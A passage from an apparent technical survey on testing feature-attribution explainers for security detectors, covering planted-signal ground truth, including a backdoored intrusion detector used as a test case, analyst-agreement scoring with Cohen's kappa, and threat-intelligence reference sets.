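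Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoided the problem by deriving the answer key from the trained model. Their tabular data had three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. After training a neural network, they lowered one feature at a time by a single step and recorded the change in the output. The altered record is always a possible one, and the answer key is correct even where the network's prediction is wrong. To score an explainer, they compared the share of importance it gave each feature with the share in the answer key and added up the overlap. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Gradients scored 0.98 and the rule-based explainer LORE scored 0.78. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP and LIME scored between 0.56 and 0.64.

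This result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because SHAP and the key measure different things. The key measures how the output changes after one small step in a feature, which is almost the same as a gradient, or slope. SHAP compared each record with a baseline of zeros. Suppose a model computes 0.5 times feature A plus 0.25 times feature B, and a record has A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. One step down in A changes the output twice as much as one step down in B, so A gets two thirds of the credit in the key. Against a baseline of zeros, A contributes 0.05 and B contributes 0.225. Exact Shapley values would score only about 0.52 on this record, even though they are correct for their own baseline, so a fair key has to use the same baseline as the explainer.

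### Planted signals

Planting adds one thing to the real data. But the model may not use the addition, because the original features already predict the class. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this flaw in an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. The test's answer key attributed the predictions entirely to the background, but a model trained on those pictures was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both.

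Zhou and colleagues solved the problem by making the original features useless. They replaced the labels on bird photos with random ones, each class equally likely, and then altered only the photos in the positive class, for instance with a watermark or a blur. A model that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time, so high accuracy proves that the model uses the alteration. Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers then measured how much of the attribution fell inside the altered region, where nearly all of it should have been. SHAP did best of five explainers, with 69% on average, but the region covered 40% of the picture, so evenly spread attribution would have scored 40%.

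Their answer key also allows for a model that relies on the absence of a watermark. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of the picture and the other has it at the bottom. A model can solve the task by checking only the top edge, so a correct explanation of a picture from the second class would highlight an empty strip. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both edges as correct. They also found that explainers were often better at highlighting the right area when a watermark was present than when the prediction depended on its absence.

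A model trained on coin-toss labels can't recognise birds, or malware if the samples are programs. A tester who wants a working detector has to keep the labels and show directly that the model uses the planted feature, by changing that feature and seeing whether the output follows. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, did this with an intrusion detector that reads 121 features of each network flow. One feature, the highest time-to-live value in the flow, ranged from 62 to 64 in their data. They set it to 66 in 1% of the flows, half of them malicious, and relabelled those malicious flows as benign.

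The trained detector was right on 99.29% of clean flows, which gave no hint of the planted rule. When the researchers wrote 66 into the test flows, accuracy on malicious flows fell from 91.34% to 5.19%, while accuracy on benign flows stayed above 99%. The detector clearly used the value. (A model like this must never go into production, since an attacker could pass it by changing one number.)

They then computed an attribution for every flow that the detector called benign, multiplying each feature's value by the slope of the detector's output with respect to that feature, and grouped flows with similar attributions. One group contained 3,233 flows, all with the value 66, and only three flows with that value fell in the main group. The planted feature differed more between the groups than any other feature did. In another experiment, the signal used both the highest and the lowest time-to-live.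 Accuracy on malicious flows fell to zero, but the difference in attribution was smaller for each feature. The study used one simulated network and tested no rival explainer, so it shows that the test is feasible on traffic data but cannot rank explanation methods.

Some malware tests have used less exact answer keys. *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?* (2021) added features to malicious Android apps until the detector classified them as benign. It counted an explanation as good if enough of the added features received positive scores. But the paper notes that added features may work only in combination with features the app already had, so a correct explanation could give some of the credit to the original features.

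In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) added exact copies of existing features to EMBER-2018, a public dataset of features from Windows programs. With 20 features copied, the originals' total SHAP score fell from 4.08 to 2.06 and the copies received 2.26, while detection was as good as before. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that SHAP diverted credit to features the detector does not need. But they also say that the detector, a set of decision trees, splits on some of the copies. It can do that only if it was trained with them, in which case it uses them and SHAP may be right. Changing a copy but not its original would have shown whether the detector uses the copy.

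### A planted field, step by step

In an invented example, a tester has 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign connections, each with 40 features. One feature is a reserved header field that is always 0. The tester changes it to 5 in half of the malicious connections, leaves the labels unchanged and trains a detector with an alert threshold of 0.50. The detector's accuracy is 97%, the same as without the planted value, so the tester can't tell from accuracy whether the detector uses that value. To find out, the tester changes the field in held-out connections.

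| Connections | Change to the field | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benign | 0 to 5 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| The same 1,000 benign | 0 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 malicious with the planted value | 5 to 0 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The first row shows that the detector uses the field. The second row is a control, to show that the detector reacts to the planted value and not just to anything unusual. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier image benchmark because it did not guarantee that the planted signal alone changed the prediction.

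In the malicious connections (last row), the field adds only 0.05 because the detector has plenty of other evidence, so an explainer that ranks it fourth there may be right. The test cases should instead be the 800 benign connections that became alerts only because of the planted value. Changing the field back cancels all 800 alerts. The explainers' background data should be benign traffic with the field at 0, because they would give the field less credit if the background were full of planted values.

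| Explainer | Ranks the field first | Puts it in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 760 (95%) | 792 (99%) |
| B | 480 (60%) | 760 (95%) |
| C | 40 (5%) | 120 (15%) |
| Random order | 20 (2.5%) | 100 (12.5%) |

Explainer C is barely better than chance. Explainer B would be adequate for an analyst who reads five reasons, but not for one who reads only the top one.

When a planted signal covers many features, the tester needs to measure both precision and recall. Suppose the tester hides a 16-byte string in a file and an explainer highlights 20 bytes, 12 of them in the string. Precision is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and recall is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Overlap, which divides the shared bytes by all the bytes in either set, is 12 out of 24, or 50%. Recall is not enough on its own, because an explainer that highlights the whole file scores 100%.

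### Transparent models

With a transparent model, the tester writes the scoring rule, calculates every contribution for a stated baseline and compares the explainer's output with those contributions. The rule shows which features the model uses, so nobody has to prove it. The usual score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. On the invented alert, the case-notes explainer has a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the true contributions, although its top reason should be fifth. Rank correlation treats every position alike, so a tester should also report how often the top reason is correct.

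Transparent models can also be used to check how a method defines a contribution. Cai and colleagues give the function $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, which the researchers treat as a failure because changing either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1. Yet the exact Shapley values are also zero, because each feature raises the output by 1 when it joins first and lowers it by 1 when it joins second. A detector that flags a mismatch between two fields would behave the same way when the fields agree. Even when the model is completely known, the answer key depends on whether the tester wants average contributions or the effect of changing one feature.

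When SHAP fills in missing values to fit the features it has kept, it can credit a feature the model ignores, like the department column in the earlier example. Mohseni and colleagues use a known model to prove that this credit can change sign. For a detector that reads feature $B$ and ignores the only other feature, $R$, the credit for $R$ is half the difference between the average score of files with the same value of $R$ and the average score of all files. If those averages are 0.7 and 0.5, $R$ gets +0.10 and appears to be evidence of malware. For the same detector and file in another collection, where files with that value average 0.3 and all files still average 0.5, $R$ gets −0.10 and appears to be evidence against malware.

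Real detectors are rarely this simple, so an evaluator might take the answer key from a transparent imitation. Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) did this outside security, for a model that predicts flight delays, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*. They sorted European flight records into six clusters, took 300 records from each and made 100 slightly altered copies of every record. They gave each of the 180,000 copies a random delay from its cluster's range. They then trained XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, on this data and took from it an overall importance weight $\omega_j$ for each feature $j$.

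Their imitation predicts a delay $\hat y$ by averaging the delays of the three most similar records, with the weights deciding which features count most towards similarity. It then divides the prediction among the features:

$$\phi_j=\hat y\,\frac{x_j\,\omega_j}{\sum_k x_k\,\omega_k}$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$. These shares served as the answer key for judging explanations of XGBoost. On a ranking score from 0 to 1 that gives the top places more weight, SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844. All five of the key's top features were in SHAP's top five, but only three were in LIME's.

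The imitation's predictions were never more than 1.22 minutes from XGBoost's, but two models can use the features differently and still predict similar delays. The formula also depends on units. Recording one feature in seconds instead of minutes would multiply its term by 60, although XGBoost would build essentially the same trees. As a check, Islam and colleagues multiplied feature values by two to six and measured how much XGBoost's predictions changed. Changing the key's top five features moved the prediction by 27.0% on average, compared with 15.9% for its bottom five. For SHAP's top and bottom five, the changes were 27.0% and 16.0%. By that check, SHAP was as good as the key used to score it, so the scores mostly measure similarity to another explainer.

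### From artificial cases to real ones

A planted signal is usually strong, confined to one place and unrelated to everything else in the record. Real reasons are often harder to separate. In the malware data that Mohseni and colleagues examined, for example, byte counts, text strings and measures of randomness rise and fall together because they describe the same file. Finding a planted header value therefore shows only that an explainer can find a strong, isolated signal in that type of model. *AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that synthetic settings may look primitive compared with real networks, but defends them as a laboratory check before deployment.

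Failing an easy planted test is stronger evidence than passing one, because an explainer that misses an obvious signal is unlikely to find a subtle one in a similar detector. Suppose that half of the available explainers would work on the real detector, and that these pass the planted test 95% of the time, while the others pass 60% of the time. A pass raises the chance that an explainer works from 50% to 61%, and a failure lowers it to 11%.

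This argument assumes that the artificial case is easier than the real one. If the test is so hard that good explainers pass only 40% of the time and bad ones 5%, a pass raises the chance that an explainer is good from 50% to 89%, while a failure lowers it only to 39%. A failure may also come from a faulty answer key or a mismatched baseline. SHAP's trouble with altered bird photos is weak evidence about how well it explains a detector that reads port numbers, since SHAP's success in that study depended heavily on the type of alteration.

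Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers train models that are sure to use known features and try the planned explainers on them before explaining the real model. A security team would use the same detector type, features and explainer settings as in production. The team can then make the task harder in stages, with a weaker signal, a signal spread over several linked fields and one whose absence matters. If an explainer finds a signal in a single field but misses one spread over four, analysts should not take a feature's absence from its list as evidence that the detector ignores that feature.

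## Collecting analysts' judgements and scoring agreement

A tester can ask analysts which features of an alert matter and compare their answers with the explainer's attribution. This checks whether the reasons given for a real alert make sense to people who know how attacks work, whereas a planted feature only tests whether the explainer can find a known signal. The result depends heavily on how the tester collects the answers, and a score that looks good may be no better than guessing.

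### Collecting the marks

Several analysts independently review the same alerts, with the detector's features listed beside each alert. For every feature, they mark whether its value makes an attack more likely, makes it less likely or makes no difference. They then pick the few features that matter most. The tester shows them the attribution only after collecting all the marks.

Asking analysts whether a feature is evidence for or against an attack avoids a common ambiguity. The signed parent process is relevant to the invented alert because it is a reason to doubt that the alert is an attack. If analysts could only tick "relevant", they would seem to agree with an explainer that presented the signature as evidence of malware.

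The attribution has to stay hidden until analysts have marked the features, because seeing it changes what they notice, an effect known as anchoring. Weerts and colleagues asked people to judge predictions about whether school students would pass mathematics, and to give their reasons. For one student, 2 of the 20 people who saw no SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw them. For another, 1 of the 17 people who saw no SHAP values mentioned higher education, compared with 8 of the 27 who did. The researchers picked these cases because the differences were large, so the typical effect is smaller. Still, analysts who see an attribution before marking features will probably agree with it more than if they had marked them first.

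Knowing the outcome causes a similar problem. An analyst who has read the incident report may mark the self-signed certificate because the report mentions it, even though it would not have stood out during triage. Weerts and colleagues warn that their participants' reflections, written in hindsight, may not match what they did during the task. The tester should therefore hide the verdict too, and avoid alerts that the analysts will remember.

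The set should include false alarms, because an attribution has to explain those too. Analysts can still say which features make a harmless connection look more or less like an attack.

Analysts may find false alarms hard to explain even when they recognise them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own SOC, four of them false alarms, and asked for a verdict and a written reason. The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right, but only 22 of those came with a valid explanation. One case was developer traffic that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one properly explained why, and some said it just felt normal.

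The researchers conclude that intuition guided many of the correct verdicts. But the analysts had only about five minutes per case, and the researchers accept that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly. Written reasons also can't capture everything an analyst knows, because some of that knowledge is tacit. Recognising a reason on a list of features takes less effort than putting it into words, but a list also tempts people to tick features they would never have looked at. A sensible compromise is to ask for a sentence of free text first and show the list afterwards.

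The free text can also include reasons that are not in the detector's inputs. In the developer case, the explanation depended on knowledge of the company that was not in the log data. An attribution cannot list a reason the detector never received, so the tester should count these reasons separately and not as the explainer's misses.

Seniority was a poor guide to whose reasons to trust in Moosmann and colleagues' study. One participant with more than ten years of IT experience gave some of the weakest explanations, while another who had a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good ones. Complete beginners may be too generous, though. In *MALSIGHT* (2024), ten people rated machine-written summaries of 79 malware functions. The two beginners gave an average score of 64.7, and the five expert reverse engineers gave 58.1. Three reverse engineers had written the reference summaries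 for these functions together, which saves time but leaves no record of where they disagreed.

### Agreement between analysts

If two analysts mark different features, no attribution can match them both. The tester therefore needs to know how well the analysts agree before scoring an explainer against them. Suppose analysts A and B each judge whether eight features are relevant to each of ten alerts, making 80 decisions each, where "relevant" means "makes an attack more likely".

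| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| A: not relevant | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 36 | 44 | 80 |

They agree on 60 decisions out of 80, or 75%, but some of that would happen by luck. A marks 40% of the features and B marks 45%. If they marked at random at those rates, they would both mark a feature 18% of the time and both leave it unmarked 33% of the time, so they would agree on 51%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

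$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.51}{1-0.51}\approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. With more than two analysts, the tester can average kappa over every pair of analysts.

The agreement of 0.49 between the two analysts is the benchmark for judging an attribution. An attribution that scores 0.45 against analyst A agrees with A almost as well as the other analyst does, and it would be unreasonable to expect much more. If the two analysts had reached 0.90, a score of 0.45 would be disappointing.

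Raw percentage agreement can be misleading when reviewers give almost every item the same rating. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers rated 420 explanations of program code, half from GPT-5.4 and half from a smaller DeepSeek model, and gave the same correctness rating to 83.1%. For GPT-5.4, one reviewer rated 205 of the 210 explanations fully correct and the other rated 209 fully correct. They must have agreed on at least 97%, but with ratings this lopsided, chance would produce about 97% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore at most 0.33 and may be about zero. For the DeepSeek model, the published totals imply that the reviewers agreed on only 68% or 69%, but kappa is higher, between 0.42 and 0.45.

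There were too few faulty explanations to show whether the reviewers could spot the same faults, so the low kappa for GPT-5.4 doesn't mean that they were careless. Kappa can be low for the same reason when analysts nearly always mark a feature, such as a new domain, or almost never mark it. The tester should publish the table of counts along with kappa so that readers can see whether a low value reflects real disagreement or too few cases of one kind.

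When kappa is low, the analysts may have understood the question differently. The tester can discuss a few practice alerts with them, rewrite the instructions and collect fresh marks on new alerts. If they still disagree, the alerts may have several reasonable explanations. Scoring the attribution against each analyst separately is then better than forcing a consensus that none of them holds.

### Overlap, and what guessing would score

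For the invented alert, suppose one analyst names the regular interval, the new domain, the self-signed certificate and the bytes sent. The top four features in the attribution are the new domain, the regular interval, port 8443 and the source subnet, so the two lists share two. Precision and recall are both 2 out of 4, or 0.50.

Four features picked at random from eight would include two of the analyst's four on average, so random picks would also score 0.50. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore zero. With 40 features, random picks would average only 0.10, and the same score of 0.50 would give a kappa of 0.44. An overlap score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of features.

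Intersection over union, the overlap score used for the planted string, is 2 out of 6, or 0.33, compared with an average of 0.36 for random picks. It is stricter than precision or recall because both extra and missing features lower it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used this kind of overlap to compare the top five features from different combinations of detector and explainer. The average scores on their four datasets ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, so the lists differed too much for all of them to match the same analyst closely. For comparison, two lists of five that share two features score 0.25.

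Besides random picks, another useful baseline is a fixed list of the features that analysts mark most often overall, with the same list scored for every alert. Fan and colleagues compared LIME's top features with the malicious behaviours that human experts had identified in several Android malware families, and judged that LIME captured the essential behaviours well. But they also noted that features related to text messages always appeared in the explanations, because many families send messages. A fixed list headed by text-message features would have matched the experts on those points without any analysis of the app.

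### Graded scores and yes-or-no marks

An attribution gives every feature a number, while analysts usually give a yes or a no. Li and Gadyatskaya give the example of an Android app in which permission to send text messages contributes 0.8 to the malware verdict and a function that opens web connections contributes 0.2. An analyst would presumably call the first important and the second unimportant, but it is unclear whether a feature that scores 0.6 should count as important. Any cut-off is a judgement, and it can change the result. The table shows the results for the invented alert when the tester counts different numbers of features.

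| Features counted | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union | Recall from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Top 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Top 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Random picks have an average precision of 0.50 in every row. A vendor could advertise perfect precision by counting two features or perfect recall by counting six. Random picks would match each of those results 21% of the time, so a result from one alert is weak evidence. The tester should fix the cut-off before seeing any attributions, preferably at the number of reasons the product shows its users, and average the scores over many alerts.

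Another option is AUROC, which needs no cut-off. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the scores for comparing explanations with text that people have highlighted. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked feature ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the invented alert, the new domain and the regular interval each rank above all four unmarked features, and the certificate and the bytes sent each rank above two. That makes 12 correct pairs out of 16, or an AUROC of 0.75.

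A rank correlation can use the direction of the marks as well. Suppose the analyst also marks the signed parent process as making an attack less likely and gives the remaining features no effect. The tester ranks the features from the strongest evidence for an attack to the strongest evidence against, once by attribution score and once by the analyst's marks, with tied features sharing an average rank. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.55. (With only eight features, random orders have a standard deviation of 0.38 around zero, so this is encouraging but not conclusive.)

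Weerts and colleagues used a weighted signed rank correlation, which counts the top and bottom of the ranking more heavily than the middle. They chose it because SHAP usually gives a few features large values and many features small ones, and the order of the small ones hardly matters. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from each end of the attribution's ranking towards the middle, the invented alert's correlation rises to 0.75, because the attribution and the analyst agree about the strongest evidence on both sides and differ mainly on the weaker evidence.

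The researchers applied this score in a pretest before the main part of their second experiment. Twenty students of computer science or industrial engineering assessed 20 school records, each with 13 features, from the data on mathematics results. The researchers split the students into two groups, and each group assessed ten records. For every feature value, the participants said whether it made the predicted outcome more likely, less likely or neither. The researchers calculated each record's average correlation with SHAP.

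Agreement varied between records but was rarely much below zero. For most records, the model was right and the average correlation was above 0.20. The researchers call this strong agreement, which is generous for a correlation of 0.20. Without a figure for how well the participants agreed with one another, it is hard to say how much higher SHAP could have scored. The participants were also not experts in school performance, so the pretest is a better guide to collecting marks than to what to expect from analysts.

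### How little expert evidence there is

In 2024, Li and Gadyatskaya searched for expert evaluations of explanations in malware detection and found only one study, by Bhusal and colleagues on malicious PDF files, which had consulted one expert. The expert, who had more than ten years of experience, looked at a table of the top ten features from eight explainers. They immediately said they would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first, followed by the maximum and minimum positions. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT met that condition.

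Citing earlier research, Bhusal and colleagues named two counts of JavaScript and the earliest position of the end-of-file marker as key signs of a malicious PDF. LIME's top ten contained two of these features and Integrated Gradients' contained one. But Integrated Gradients' list had all three of the expert's image features in the right order, while LIME's had none. Which explainer looks better therefore depends on whether the benchmark is the researchers' judgement or the expert's. The expert had also seen the attributions before stating a preference, which may have anchored that preference.

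A second expert examined explanations of an anomaly in system logs and was surprised that about half of the methods gave the most weight to the first event, a routine message about receiving data. The expert thought a different event should have received the most weight. Two interviews are too few to show how often such problems occur or whether other experts would agree.

Larger collections of expert labels have appeared since then. *MOLOT System Card* (Lopatkin, Mitrofanov et al., 2026) describes a detector of malicious software packages for which experts labelled the malicious lines in 373 Python files and 21 JavaScript files by hand. MOLOT's explanations also point to lines, because it calculates a SHAP score for each suspicious action in the code and reports where the highest-ranked actions occur. It lists only actions with positive scores, so evidence that the code is harmless doesn't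 appear as a reason for the alert.

*Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) compared its system's output with malicious code that people had tagged by hand. The system found 97.2% of the malicious methods (the small blocks of code that make up an app), which is strong evidence that it can locate malicious code. However, the tags mark where the malicious code is, not which parts of it an analyst would give as reasons for calling the app malicious. This comparison therefore doesn't replace a study in which several analysts independently mark the same alerts, including false alarms.

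### What agreement is evidence of

The vendor's case-notes explainer ranks the certificate first, followed by the new domain, the regular interval and the bytes sent. These are the analyst's four features, so the explainer scores 1.00 for precision, recall and kappa. The correct attribution scores only 0.50, 0.50 and zero, so a buyer who chose an explainer by its agreement with analysts would choose the vendor's, which is wrong about the model.

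*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises this objection to all measures of alignment with human knowledge. A high score is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it does not establish whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Rewarding agreement may also do harm. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and its pursuit as an ethical issue, since people also use explanations to justify and persuade. Jacovi and Goldberg add that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In a SOC, a detector that relies on a shortcut could stay in service for months because such explanations would make every alert seem to have a sensible reason.

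Experts cannot judge whether an attribution is faithful, but if other tests have already shown that it is, its agreement with the experts' judgements is evidence about the detector. No analyst marks the source subnet, so its high rank in a faithful attribution shows that the detector is using it as a shortcut.

*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) builds a procedure on this idea for detectors of malicious Windows programs. It extracts the features that matter most to a detector. An expert finds each feature in the bytes of sample files and labels it as a reflection of the program's behaviour or an artefact. If most are artefacts, the detector has probably learned something other than the threat. The procedure is repeated with different training data to check whether the same bias recurs.

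Agreement can be used this way only if the explainer is known to be sound. Bhusal and colleagues found that most explainers gave weight to PDF features that do not indicate malice, such as a count based on the file's keywords. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poster* that it was unclear whether the model or the explanation method was at fault.

Duplicate information weakens the evidence further. If SHAP divides the credit between a feature and its copy, as it did for Mohseni and colleagues, an analyst who marks only the original will seem to disagree with an attribution that favours the copy. The tester can reduce this problem by grouping linked features before the analysts mark them and summing the attribution scores within each group.

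The expert may also have missed something. SHAP's top ten features for the PDF detector included "author_dot", which the malware expert had never considered a sign of malware but found interesting. In a marking exercise, the expert would probably have left it unmarked, which would have lowered SHAP's score. The feature might reflect a real habit of malware writers, or an accident of how someone collected the files. The expert asked for examples in which the feature had helped, and those would be a better basis for deciding than the original mark.

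## Using threat intelligence as a reference and updating it

Analysts can mark only the alerts they have time to read. Threat intelligence can supply reference sets for thousands more, because investigators elsewhere have already described how many kinds of malware behave. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan to use it this way for malicious Windows programs. They treat agreement with the intelligence as evidence that an explanation is plausible, and agreement with analysts can't show more than that either. But threat intelligence has gaps, often appears after the attack, and keeps changing while the detector stays the same.

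### From a report to a reference set

The tester first chooses sources that describe what attackers did in confirmed incidents. Many public sources have a different purpose. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) checked public sources against 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure and 12 control cases, mostly serious vulnerabilities with no public report of harm within 180 days. The US National Vulnerability Database had entries linked to 20% of the attacks and 92% of the controls, because it lists flaws whether or not anyone exploits them. Alerts from the government team US-CERT covered 28% of the attacks and none of the controls. Research by security firms covered the most attacks, 78%, but also a third of the controls.

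The tester then lists the behaviours in each report and looks for a feature that would show each one. Suppose a security firm publishes a report on a new malware family in January, and two people compare the report with the invented detector's eight features.

| Reported behaviour | Feature | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Registers a fresh domain for each victim | New domain | Include |
| Contacts the domain every 60 seconds | Regular connection interval | Include |
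| Connects on port 8443 | Port 8443 | Include |
| Sends stolen files in small pieces | Bytes sent | Leave out |
| Deletes its own installer | None | Outside the detector's inputs |

The first person wanted to include the bytes sent. The second objected that data sent in small pieces would look like ordinary traffic in that column, so they left it out. The second person should therefore map the features independently, not just approve a finished list. Alharbi and Syed will have two people map features to ATT&CK techniques separately and will report their agreement as kappa.

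The deleted installer should not count against recall, since the detector never sees the disk. The tester should instead report coverage, which here is three behaviours out of five. Alharbi and Syed will publish coverage with every agreement score. If none of a file's top features corresponds to a behaviour, they will mark the file as not interpretable and not score it. They will also shuffle the mapping between features and techniques and rescore everything to see how much agreement arises by chance. They published the plan in November 2026 and have no results yet.

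Each entry in the reference set needs a record of its source, the publication date, the two mappers, the date they finished and the version of the detector's feature list. The record also needs the ATT&CK version, because technique identifiers change. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had to convert outdated identifiers to current ones before comparing techniques that AI systems had reported with published ones.

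Some products show attributions and threat intelligence together without comparing them. *CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) describes a system for the networks that control solar panels and batteries. The system gives a language model an alert's SHAP scores and related ATT&CK techniques, and it records where each technique came from. It does not measure how well the scores and techniques agree, but an analyst who sees them side by side could easily assume that they do.

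### Feature alignment scores

Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, give formulas for scoring an attribution against a reference set. Let $E_x(k)$ be the top $k$ features for alert $x$, and let $F_c$ be the reference set for attack class $c$. Feature alignment precision, recall and F1 are

$$\mathrm{FAP}=\frac{|E_x(k)\cap F_c|}{|E_x(k)|},\qquad \mathrm{FAR}=\frac{|E_x(k)\cap F_c|}{|F_c|},\qquad \mathrm{FAF1}=\frac{2\,|E_x(k)\cap F_c|}{|E_x(k)|+|F_c|}$$

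Precision and recall have the same definitions as for the analysts' lists, except that the reference set replaces an analyst's choices. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

Alquliti and colleagues tested three detectors on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network attacks. The detectors were a random forest, a deep neural network and a CNN-BiLSTM, a network that also looks for patterns over time. They used SHAP to explain all three. For each attack class, they looked up the matching ATT&CK techniques and followed links from these to D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, to find the signs that defenders should watch for. They do not mention a second person checking this mapping. Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and F1, averaged over the attack classes.

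| Detector | Top 5 features | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.09 / 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.63 / 0.19 |
| Deep neural network | 0.30 / 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.70 / 0.27 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.17 / 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.82 / 0.32 |

The deep neural network did best on short lists, although only 30% of its top five features were in the reference set. The table has no random baseline, but one can be estimated. The reference set for denial-of-service attacks, one of the largest, has ten features, and a CICIDS2017 record has nearly 80, so random picks would have a precision of about 0.13 for that class and less for most others. The random forest's explanations therefore matched the threat intelligence about as well as random picks would have.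 The high recall in the last column is also less impressive because 40 features are about half of those available.

Alquliti and colleagues suggest that better alignment makes alerts more useful and quicker to understand, but no analysts took part in the study. The random forest may also have detected attacks well by using evidence missing from the reference sets.

Their class scores average over correctly classified attacks only, which leaves out false alarms. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are attacks with an average F1 of 0.80 and 80 are false alarms with an average of 0.20. The class score would be 0.80, but the average over all the alerts analysts read would be 0.32. A tester can include a false alarm by scoring it against the reference set for the attack the detector predicted. A high score means the harmless connection did look like that attack, while a low score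 means the detector raised the alert for reasons the intelligence does not support. Alharbi and Syed plan a related test of whether agreement is higher for the high-priority files the detector classified correctly than for those it got wrong.

Two of the six attack classes, bots and infiltration, had recall of zero at every cut-off because their reference sets contained no features. These zeros don't measure the quality of the explanations, so "not scored" would be a better entry. The average recalls of 0.70 and 0.82 in the table presumably exclude both classes, since the average could not exceed 0.67 with them included.

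The formulas also ignore whether a feature is evidence for or against an attack. Fan and colleagues show five explanations of the same Android app. LIME scored the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP scored it as evidence against. The formulas would count a report that the malware steals text messages as a match for both. A reference set, like analysts' marks, should therefore record whether each feature is evidence for or against an attack.

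### Matching descriptions with expert reports

Intelligence reports describe behaviour in sentences, so another approach is to turn the attribution into sentences too. *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces XMal, an Android malware detector that does this. XMal takes the six features with the highest weights in its neural network, looks up what each one does and uses fixed rules to combine the results into a short description.

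The researchers tested XMal on 170 malicious apps. Ten came from China's National Internet Emergency Center, whose experts had already analysed them, and the other 160 came from 16 malware families, ten from each. For the families, the researchers combined reports by Symantec and Microsoft with the centre's analyses. They split each report and each XMal description into "concepts", or small units of behaviour, and counted the matches. The expert report on the Adrd family had six concepts: the malware activates, does so when the phone starts, accesses the internet, downloads components, steals information and sends it to a remote server. XMal's description had five concepts, all correct, but missed the download. Precision was 5 out of 5 and recall was 5 out of 6, for an F1 of 0.91.

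The average over all 170 apps was 0.80, which is good, but XMal may not have needed explanations specific to each app to get it. Thirteen of the 16 families steal information and send it to a server, so a fixed sentence about stealing data would match part of most reports. The cut-off of six features was also chosen using this score. On 50 apps, six features gave an average of 0.92, compared with 0.45 for one and 0.58 for ten.

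The score was only 0.33 for the FakeInstaller family and 0.58 for SMSreg. Most apps in these families have at most two malicious behaviours, so six features were too many to describe them. But the expert report could also be incomplete. For one FakeInstaller app, XMal's description included collecting device information and running in the background, which the report did not mention. When Wu and colleagues examined the app by hand, they found that it did both.

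Translating features into sentences can also add errors. XMal translates the permission to send text messages into a statement that the app texts premium-rate numbers, but one app in the test sent a download link to everyone in the victim's contacts. The feature was relevant but the sentence about it was wrong, so a concept score measures both the translation rules and the attribution.

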